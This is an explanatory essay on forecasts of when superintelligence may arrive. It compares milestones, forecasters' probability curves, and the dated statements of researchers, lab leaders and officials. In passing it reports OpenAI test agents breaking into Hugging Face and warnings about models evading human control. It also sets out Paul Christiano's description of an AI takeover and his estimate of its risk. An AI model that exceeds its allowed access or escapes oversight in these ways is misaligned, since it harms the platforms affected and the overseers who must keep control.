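# Who counts as an expert on AI timelines, and how to read the experts' disagreement about superintelligence

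## What is being forecast, and what the two sides claim

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and public officials offer timelines for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and their dates differ by decades. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Later in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The progressive news site Common Dreams reported his post alongside one by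 Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist at the University of New Hampshire, who wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming." The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, falls between these views. Its median date for a related milestone was 2050, assuming the milestone arrives this century.

Different definitions explain some of this gap, but not all of it. Only Wang and Prescod-Weinstein spoke of superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though nearly everyone who uses the term sets a different threshold. But on ability alone, the institute set a lower threshold than Lifland and colleagues did, a 90th-percentile professional rather than a top expert,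 and its panel still named a year more than two decades later than theirs.

People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The step from expert-level AI to superintelligence might take months if this feedback is strong, but could take much longer if it is weak, for instance because experiments need more computing power than anyone has. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) produces both outcomes in its simulations. Eli Lifland's own estimate in that post was a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within one year, and a 60 percent chance within three.

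### What a median year leaves out

A forecast given as a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster thinks. A full timeline is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50 percent.

A forecaster whose median date for superintelligence is 2040 may also see a 15 percent chance that it arrives by 2030 and a 25 percent chance that it doesn't arrive before 2070. A newspaper would print "2040", but someone deciding what to prepare for now should care more about the 15 percent. Another forecaster with the same median might give only 2 percent by 2030, so the two would share a headline date but differ about sevenfold on the chance of superintelligence in the next few years.

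Scott Alexander gives such a curve in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. For AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, he gives a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Someone who hears only the 2034 median may take him for a moderate and miss the 25 percent chance he gives to 2027. Curves like this also tend to have a long right-hand tail, so a forecaster with an early median can still have a good deal of doubt. In December 2025 Lifland gave automated coding a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and 50 percent by mid-2032, but 90 percent only by 2085.

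Forecasts also often carry a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 80 percent gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though medians do not multiply exactly. Without the condition, the even-odds year therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Lifland and colleagues assume instead that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, so their dates are not quite the same as what they think will happen.

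### The milestones in use

Six milestones come up often. Two come from the AI Futures Project. Another, high-level machine intelligence, comes from surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. Two more come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and revise forecasts.

| Milestone | What an AI must do | What to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Lifland and colleagues | Research AI so well that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Covers a single field |
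| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), AI Futures Project | Match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Leaves out physical work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Includes physical work and sets a cost limit |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks | Must be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
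| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Pass a Turing-type chat test, a test of common-sense reading and a school mathematics exam, and learn one old video game | Includes no actual job |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | Pass a long, adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car | Includes robotics but no long projects |

A Turing test asks whether judges can tell a machine's conversation from a person's.

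These milestones don't fall on a single scale. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher while no AI could yet run a lawsuit or manage a hospital ward. The AI Futures Project concedes that its own conversion from research ability to general ability is "very rough". As 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the stronger Metaculus question includes a robotics requirement that could delay its date until after AI can do remote office jobs. But an AI might also meet the question's definition and still be unable to do most of those jobs, because the definition doesn't test for long independent work or new scientific insight. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity with a strong interest in AI risk, but readers can check this complaint against the criteria themselves.

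The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, produced a median of 2047 for HLMI, which is about tasks, and 2116 for a question about whole occupations. Even within one group, the meaning of "AGI" varies. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used it to mean TED-AI, a much stricter standard than Alexander's 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

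None of the six is superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has also tried to quantify superintelligence, requiring that the gap between it and the best humans be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition is helpful, though there is no agreed unit for measuring such gaps. A claim that "superintelligence" will arrive in 2027 may be a claim about SAR or TED-AI plus a belief about how fast superintelligence would follow.

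### An official name for ordinary AI

The US government has made this vocabulary harder to use. On 22 September, Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that President Donald Trump wanted official documents to call AI "super intelligence". A week later, Trump told reporters that this was "the official name in the United States" and that he would sign an order, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’: Trump doubles down on renaming AI ‘superintelligence’*. He signed it within days. The order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), requires the executive branch, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

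The order changed a name and made no forecast. In federal documents since then, "super intelligence" can mean a chatbot that answers questions about passports. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* explained on 2 October that the AI industry uses the term for systems more capable than humans across every imaginable skill. So when Trump calls SI bigger than the Industrial Revolution, he is praising AI in general, not claiming that machines have passed, or are about to pass, the best human minds.

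A workable test for which meaning is intended is to replace the phrase with "AI". If the sentence still makes the same claim, it is not about superintelligence in the technical sense. A statement about the technical kind will normally compare a system with the best humans. Spelling does not reliably separate the meanings, since the Hindustan Times prints Trump's term as one word in its headline. The speaker's job is not a reliable guide either. Tom's Hardware noted that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, adopted the new name in Trump's presence, while Common Dreams had to tell its readers that Wang was not using the word in Trump's sense.

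### How soon, and how dangerous

Here, a proponent is someone who thinks superintelligence is likely, or a serious possibility, within about five years, and a skeptic is someone who thinks it is unlikely in that time. Both terms refer only to views about timing.

Williams (2026) fairly states the proponents' case in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Proponents claim that within a few years, AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI. They expect this loop to quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and expect those systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive. One can accept an earlier claim and doubt a later one. Alexander, for example, takes near-term AGI seriously but gives only a 50 percent chance that AI will go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than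 ten years.

Dan Williams, a skeptic, thinks the good skeptical arguments show at most that proponents are wrong about speed and scale. On this view, self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence will be patchier and weaker, and the economy will take longer to change, but proponents are right about the direction. This differs greatly from Prescod-Weinstein's flat denial. Skeptics who say "later" need different evidence from those who say "never", and it is a mistake to use evidence for one claim to support the other.

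Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is a separate question from when it will arrive, but public debate keeps confusing the two. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, complained that commentators divide people into "doomers" and "optimists" when most of the supposed optimists do not expect superintelligence and have no faith that it would be kind. A person can be calm about AI because she trusts it or because she doubts it will become that capable, and news that it is improving fast ought to affect her differently in each case.

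Treating the questions separately gives four positions. In the table, "danger" means danger from the AI itself, not harm that people do with it.

| | Grave danger | Little danger, or benefits foremost |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence soon** | Tao Lin | Mark Zuckerberg |
| **Not soon, or not at all** | Fazl Barez | Chanda Prescod-Weinstein |

Lin works on safeguards at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* reported in November 2026 that his personal forecast is broadly superhuman AI by about the end of 2027, and that he puts the risk of human extinction at roughly 20 percent. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an open letter of July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that he was extremely optimistic about what it would do for human progress. He also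 mentioned safety concerns, so his place in the table reflects what he emphasized.

Barez, a senior research fellow at Oxford who works on AI safety, doesn't quite fit his corner. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian report from January 2026, says he disagreed with the dates in *AI 2027* but declined to offer his own. He still held that AI could be the last technology humanity builds if nobody solves the safety problem, and he worried most about people losing control gradually. Prescod-Weinstein does see a danger, but it comes from the "technofascists" who would use the software. Someone who shares her view might want AI regulated as strictly as Lin does, for reasons unrelated to any forecast date.

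"Proponent" therefore does not mean advocate. Lin wants slower development. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they think the date is near. It would be a mistake to read "superintelligence by 2027" as a sales pitch from them, or to assume that Barez sees no risk because he is skeptical of the date.

Few readers can check a model of AI progress themselves, so they have to rely on other people's judgment. The sources here are a team of full-time forecasters, two Meta executives, two safety researchers (one at a leading laboratory and one at a university), a cosmologist, and a panel of experts who answered a questionnaire. Some of them may know a great deal about what AI can do this month and little about how fast institutions change, or the reverse. Readers therefore have to decide how much weight to give each source on each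 part of the question.

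## Who the main figures are and what dates they give

Many of the warnings about superintelligence that made news in the autumn of 2026 included a time frame, but often for something other than the arrival of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton was talking about how long Congress has left to act, Paul Christiano about when AI might take over, and Geoffrey Irving about the years in which human choices will still matter. All three must think that very capable AI could come soon for their warnings to make sense, but a warning about risk within three years is not a probability that superintelligence will arrive by a given year. Most actual forecasts are for AGI or automated research, and some are well over a year old.

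### Researchers

These researchers all have technical knowledge, though several are experts in something other than large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Researcher | Credentials and post | Statement on timing | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award; University of Montreal and LawZero | November 2026: danger may come earlier than he had thought; no date | August 2023: human-level AI between 2028 and 2043 |
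| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award, Nobel Prize; retired from Google | November 2026: AI smarter than people is no longer a decade off | 2070 at the earliest, then 2028 to 2053 |
| Yann LeCun | Turing Award; AMI Labs, formerly Meta | May 2026: LLMs are not intelligent | October 2024: several years, perhaps a decade |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist; New York University, emeritus | December 2024: a bet against wide-ranging AI ability by the end of 2027 | – |
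| Melanie Mitchell | Computer scientist; Santa Fe Institute | 2021: AI is harder than researchers think; no date | – |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Computer scientists; Princeton | April 2025: decades for AI to transform the economy | – |
| Andrej Karpathy | Helped found OpenAI; former head of AI at Tesla | October 2025: AGI about a decade away | – |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist; former head of MIT's AI laboratory | 2018: even odds of AGI by 2200 | – |

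Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to a November 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Hinton and LeCun for work on the neural networks that today's AI runs on. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build trustworthy AI. Canada and Germany jointly gave it $300 million in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

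Yoshua Bengio used to think human-level AI was a long way off. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that researchers had thought it was "decades or centuries" away, "but it might be just in a few years." Before 2023, he publicly worried mostly about lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT made him more anxious about the technology itself. He joined a call for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, and in May 2023 he told the Associated Press, in a report carried by TRT World, that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns.

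The numbers that people still cite come from an essay he posted on his own website that August. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, gives them as 2028 to 2043 with 90 percent confidence on its page *Timelines to AGI*. The page also quotes him asking himself, "And what if it was, indeed, just a few years?"

Bengio's 90 percent range leaves a 10 percent chance that the true date falls outside it. If he meant to split that evenly between earlier and later dates, he was giving human-level AI about a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The range doesn't show which part of those fifteen years he thought most likely. PauseAI lists the range under "AGI or superintelligent AI", but his essay was about human-level AI, and superintelligence is a further step.

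Bengio's statements in 2026 are more urgent but still contain no date. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that act on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called such incidents a real-world preview of losing control of AI. A week later, an interview with him appeared under the headline "We're losing control", though he put it more mildly, saying that there was a reason why companies were saying so. He also described the destruction of humanity as "an extreme" and said that a shutdown of the banking system would be very serious too.

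In November a CBS News interviewer told Bengio that many experts expect models far beyond human intelligence sooner rather than later, and asked whether he agreed. He replied that his "perception of when things could go wrong" had moved earlier, because of the Hugging Face break-in and the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. His answer was about danger, which might come from systems well short of superintelligence. He seems to mean it, since LawZero has switched to research goals that could produce results sooner.

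Bengio therefore refuses to rule out a near date, but he doesn't predict one. He argues for slowing down on the grounds that companies are building machines they don't know how to control, and that argument doesn't require a median date. Citing him for "superintelligence by 2028" credits him with a forecast he hasn't made. Citing the far end of his old range as proof that he is relaxed is also wrong, because he has since moved his estimate earlier by an amount he hasn't stated. The report he chairs can't substitute for a personal forecast either. International Business Times noted that its 2026 edition found today's deployed systems incapable of taking control of humanity, but that finding is about current systems rather than future ones.

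Hinton's estimates have moved at least as far. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and told a conference that May that "until very recently" he had thought the threat to humanity was a long way off. PauseAI gives his first estimate as 2070 at the earliest and a later one as 2028 to 2053. By November 2026 he had moved again. Myle, in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, cites the newspaper Metro for the claim that Hinton once put systems more intelligent than people at least a decade away and no longer does. Myle adds that Hinton was reportedly preparing to tell governments at a Dublin summit that AI poses a meaningful risk of killing people within roughly three years. These secondhand accounts don't quite fit together, since a range that started in 2028 already allowed for less than a decade. His timelines have clearly shortened, but the accounts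 are too imprecise to turn into probabilities by year.

Two of Hinton's other numbers are easy to mistake for arrival dates. In September he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that he said Congress had "maybe a year" left, which was a political deadline.

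LeCun has left Meta, although International Business Times still placed him there in September 2026, and his new company, AMI Labs, works on AI that goes beyond LLMs. In May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argued that current LLMs aren't intelligent, because real intelligence shows in solving a new problem without having trained for it. In a post on X in October 2024, he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and that this was not very different from the view of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had spoken of a few thousand days. So the skeptic whom proponents most often argue with has given a date that some of them could accept. He thinks most of the industry is using the wrong method, but someone who believes that can still expect a different one to succeed fairly soon.

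Most of the other skeptics in the table are also disputing something other than the date. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell argued that researchers keep mistaking success on narrow tasks for progress toward general intelligence. (She is not Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who complained in 2023 that Hinton was skipping over present harms "to worry about something farther off".) Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect slow change largely because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools, which could remain true even if a laboratory built a very capable system next year.

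Marcus's claim is easier to check. He bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brooks gave his very late date to Martin Ford for the interview book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), four years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what he would say now.

Karpathy doesn't fit neatly on either side. He gave his estimate of a decade on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which makes him a skeptic by the five-year test. He then wrote on X that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those at a typical San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismiss AI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, is in a similar position. He said in May that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still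 can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

### Laboratory leaders

Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Jakub Pachocki were researchers before they took leadership roles, and can judge technical results for themselves. Altman, Alexandr Wang, Mark Zuckerberg and Mustafa Suleyman are mainly founders and managers who depend more on what their researchers tell them. All seven can see unreleased models and have money or reputation at stake.

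| Leader | Post and background | Statement on timing | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI; former startup investor | February 2026: early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away | January 2025: AGI probably before January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic; trained as a physicist | January 2026: "powerful AI" possibly one to two years away | January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 |
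| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; Nobel Prize in Chemistry | May 2026: AGI possible within five years | March 2025: five to ten years |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | October 2025: superintelligence possibly less than a decade away | – |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer of Meta; co-founded Scale AI | November 2026: superintelligence "is arriving" | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | July 2025: superintelligence "now in sight" | – |
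| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Microsoft AI; co-founded DeepMind | February 2026: AI able to do most office tasks within 12 to 18 months | – |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gathered several of the 2025 statements and treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. Altman's statement was about AGI, which he thought would "probably get developed" before the end of Donald Trump's term. A year later, in a speech at an AI summit in India, he made the stronger claim that OpenAI might be only a couple of years from early versions of true superintelligence.

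Amodei used neither word when he predicted AI that would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", though the description comes close to superintelligence. He was more careful in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which said that powerful AI might be one or two years away but could be considerably further off. His later essays concern how fast companies should develop AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197*, a December issue of his newsletter, that the newest, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, lays out what Amodei wants from AI legislation.

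Hassabis is known for restraint, so his closing remarks at Google's developer conference in May attracted attention. He said humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which machines drive progress faster than people can follow. He thinks AGI is possible by about mid-2031, which makes him a proponent only if superintelligence would follow AGI quickly. His colleague Vinyals made more reserved remarks the same month.

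Pachocki's best-known date, March 2028, is a target. In an OpenAI broadcast in October 2025, he and Altman announced that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by then. A company may choose a target partly to motivate its staff, and can miss it without anyone having made a bad forecast. Pachocki's statement about superintelligence was much looser. He said it might be less than ten years away, which allows for a date as late as 2035.

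In his post of 22 November, Wang said human decisions over the next twelve months would have great consequence, but he did not say when superintelligence would arrive. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with the company's Claude model. Wang reasoned that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than such a proof, so AI should soon be able to do that research. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treated the problem as solved, while Common Dreams described the proof as unverified. Wang added the next day that leaders of other laboratories had already said much the same and that the path was "not inevitable".

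In that second post, Wang also said that Zuckerberg wants every laboratory, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve people and customers, not for recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg may still believe that superintelligence is in sight. But the policy Wang ascribes to him would leave little computing power for the process that most proponents expect to produce it quickly, so forecasts that assume no laboratory holds back would give dates that are too early.

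Suleyman's case shows why it helps to check a person's own words. Gizmodo called him "famously a non-believer" who had dismissed the pursuit of superintelligence as "absurd", but his statements don't fit that label. He seems to have used the word in an interview to describe research into machine consciousness. In November 2025 he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft and published an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, about the limited and controllable kind he wants to build. Three months later he told the Financial Times that AI would reach a lower milestone, human-level performance on most professional tasks, within 12 to 18 months.

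### Forecasters and evaluators

Forecasters study when superintelligence might arrive, and evaluators measure what current systems can do. Their knowledge is technical, though often statistical. Most of them have never trained a leading model; Christiano is the main exception.

| Forecaster or evaluator | Credentials and post | Statement on timing | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project; formerly on OpenAI's governance team | November 2026: a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027 | August 2026: even odds of SAR before 2029 |
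| Eli Lifland | AI Futures Project; competitive forecaster | November 2026: median for SAR in 2027 | Median around 2030 |
| Ajeya Cotra | METR; formerly at the funder Open Philanthropy | Early 2026: AI agents doing 100-hour software tasks by the end of the year | Median for transformative AI of 2050 (given in 2020), then 2040 (2022) |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center; board of the OpenAI Foundation | November 2026: "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years | October 2023: 40 percent by 2040 for AI far beyond human ability |
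| Ege Erdil | Co-founded Mechanize; formerly at Epoch AI | April 2025: about 2045 for AI that can do any remote job | – |
| Ramez Naam | Technology writer and investor | November 2026: real-world data contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence | – |

Kokotajlo has moved his dates both earlier and later. His team's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, although some team members expected it later. By January 2026 he had pushed his dates back, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, told the paper that many people had moved their timelines later in the past year as they saw how "jagged" AI's performance was, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

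In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later the team abandoned those dates, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, on the pace of work inside Anthropic. Lifland moved his median by about three years. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," Kokotajlo wrote. His stated view was different in January, August and mid-November, so the month of a forecast matters a great deal.

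Lifland also wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. roon, an OpenAI employee, replied that people use such phrases for anything from total extinction to a gradual loss of influence. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected these reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* on 18 November and disagreed with the central forecast. He put SAR in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and thought some people were overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He also wrote that anyone who gives it no meaningful chance is clearly mistaken. He counts as a proponent under the five-year definition, but here he urged people to update more slowly.

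Christiano may have the broadest experience of anyone named here. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training method, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behavior, was essential to ChatGPT. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, still advises it, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee. He spoke only for himself in his November Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

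Christiano called it his most important sentence that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, so that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. Such systems would presumably have to exceed people in most of the ways that matter, so the sentence implies a serious chance of something close to superintelligence by late 2029. He sees meaningful risk even within 6 to 12 months but expects much of the risk to come later. He said that he had no quantitative model or reference class of similar events to base this on, and that any number would be a subjective opinion.

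Myle wrote that Christiano put the three-year risk at roughly a coin flip if development is rapid. But in the transcript, Christiano gives that estimate for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, and he doesn't tie it to three years. He hopes the true probability is much lower, though he thinks it is exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In October 2023 he told Patel there was a 15 percent chance by 2030, and a 40 percent chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, an imagined structure that would capture most of the sun's energy. He has probably moved earlier since then, but nobody can say by how many years because the older numbers were for a different event.

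Cotra's record is easier to follow because she has announced each change herself. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy compared the computing power needed to train AI with estimates for the human brain. It gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from early 2026, she turned to a nearer-term measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete about half the time. She guessed that the time horizon for software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She also wondered whether the measure still makes sense at that length, since a team can divide up several weeks of work but can't usefully divide a one-hour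 bug fix. Her guess is about software and doesn't translate directly into a date for AGI.

Erdil uses the same kinds of trends as the early forecasters but reaches a date about two decades later. He told Patel in April 2025 that AI able to replace any remote worker was likely to arrive around 2045. He still expects large economic effects before then, and his company builds training environments meant to help automate jobs. His estimate predates the evidence from 2026.

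Naam, who writes about technology and invests in clean energy, answered the November forecasts within two weeks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared published forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, although he called its abilities impressive. He has less technical standing than Christiano, but readers can check his argument because it rests on figures from the laboratories.

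### Officials

Government statements on timing usually rest on briefings or defend a policy. In August 2025, after the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, two of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted that one model would pull ahead by improving itself, whereas the leading models were converging on similar performance. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI and former venture capitalist, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong".

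Both men know the technology industry well, but neither is an AI researcher, and they were arguing against regulation at the time. Sacks's observation that the models were bunched together was reasonable evidence against one company pulling far ahead of the rest, but much weaker evidence against all of them advancing quickly together. Krishnan went too far in saying "proven", because one disappointing product can't show what the next two or three years will bring.

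Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI under President Biden, had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit. Buchanan is a scholar of technology and national security who, like Sacks, knew the field mostly through policy work and contact with the companies. Officials from two administrations with similar access to the laboratories contradicted each other in the same year, so there is little reason to assume that officials have seen secret evidence that settles the date.

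Jay Clayton's job title could also mislead people. In October 2026 Trump chose him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. His statements on AI draw on policy work and whatever briefings he receives. His office's name uses Trump's new term for all AI, so the appointment is not evidence that the government expects superintelligence in the technical sense.

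Irving worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. He has since left and is now chief scientist of an organization called Resolution, so his recent statements don't represent the institute. In a TIME essay on 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and said that actions over the next "two to 10 years" will decide the outcome.

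The period Irving named is a window for action, wide enough to include Kokotajlo's dates and those of people who expect nothing of the kind before the mid-2030s. He meant the 50 percent to reflect how many basic disagreements about AI remain open, and said he was not claiming precision. He doesn't expect the people involved to resolve those disagreements before it is too late to change course.

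## Whether the two sides belong to one expert community

Irving doubts that the people involved will settle their disagreements in time, which raises the question of what they have in common. If proponents and skeptics learned the same things, read the same papers and accept the same kinds of evidence, then a twenty-year gap between their predicted dates shows how hard timelines are to predict. If they are separate groups that seldom read each other, some of the gap may come from that separation and might shrink once they talk.

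The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known definition of a community of experts. In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, he described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. His examples included the scientists who pressed for a treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals.

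The sociologist Harry Collins had a much less demanding idea. He studied the physicists who argued in the 1970s about whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves, and he used the term "core set" for the scientists actively engaged in such a controversy. They did experiments or theoretical work that bore on the answer, but they didn't have to agree or even trust one another's laboratories.

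Proponents and skeptics are not one epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they disagree about what drives AI progress. The proponents alone probably don't qualify either, since Mark Zuckerberg and Tao Lin want very different policies. But there seems to be a core set with members from both sides. It would include the METR staff who studied the pace of work at Anthropic, the OpenAI researchers who published their own figures later in November, and perhaps Naam, who used company data to argue against the forecasters. It would exclude Prescod-Weinstein and most of the company heads. Hinton is a harder case, because his discoveries concern how neural networks learn, and the dispute is now largely about how fast AI can speed up research.

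Both definitions bundle together things that can come apart, so it is more informative to check them one at a time.

### Training

Differences in education do not explain the disagreement, as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun show most clearly. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, Bengio and LeCun worked together at Bell Labs a few years later, and in 2015 all three wrote the review article "Deep Learning" for *Nature*. They then shared the Turing Award, yet LeCun now has a low opinion of the methods whose progress alarms the other two.

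Apart from these three, people's training varies about as much within each side as between the two sides. Among the proponents, Christiano has a doctorate in computer science and Kokotajlo was a graduate student in philosophy. Among the skeptics, Narayanan is a computer scientist known for his work on data privacy, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist. So neither side has all the real AI researchers.

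### Papers and conferences

The evidence from co-authorship is more mixed. More than 20 researchers published a joint paper on 28 September 2026 about what might happen if AI takes over AI research. GovAI's summary page, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists Hinton and Bengio as authors, along with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Andrew Barto, who shared a later Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, is also an author, as are the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, adds that another author, Dawn Song of Berkeley, is Meta's vice president of AI research. The paper's authors therefore include people who work for four competing companies, though Stan also notes that everyone wrote in a personal capacity.

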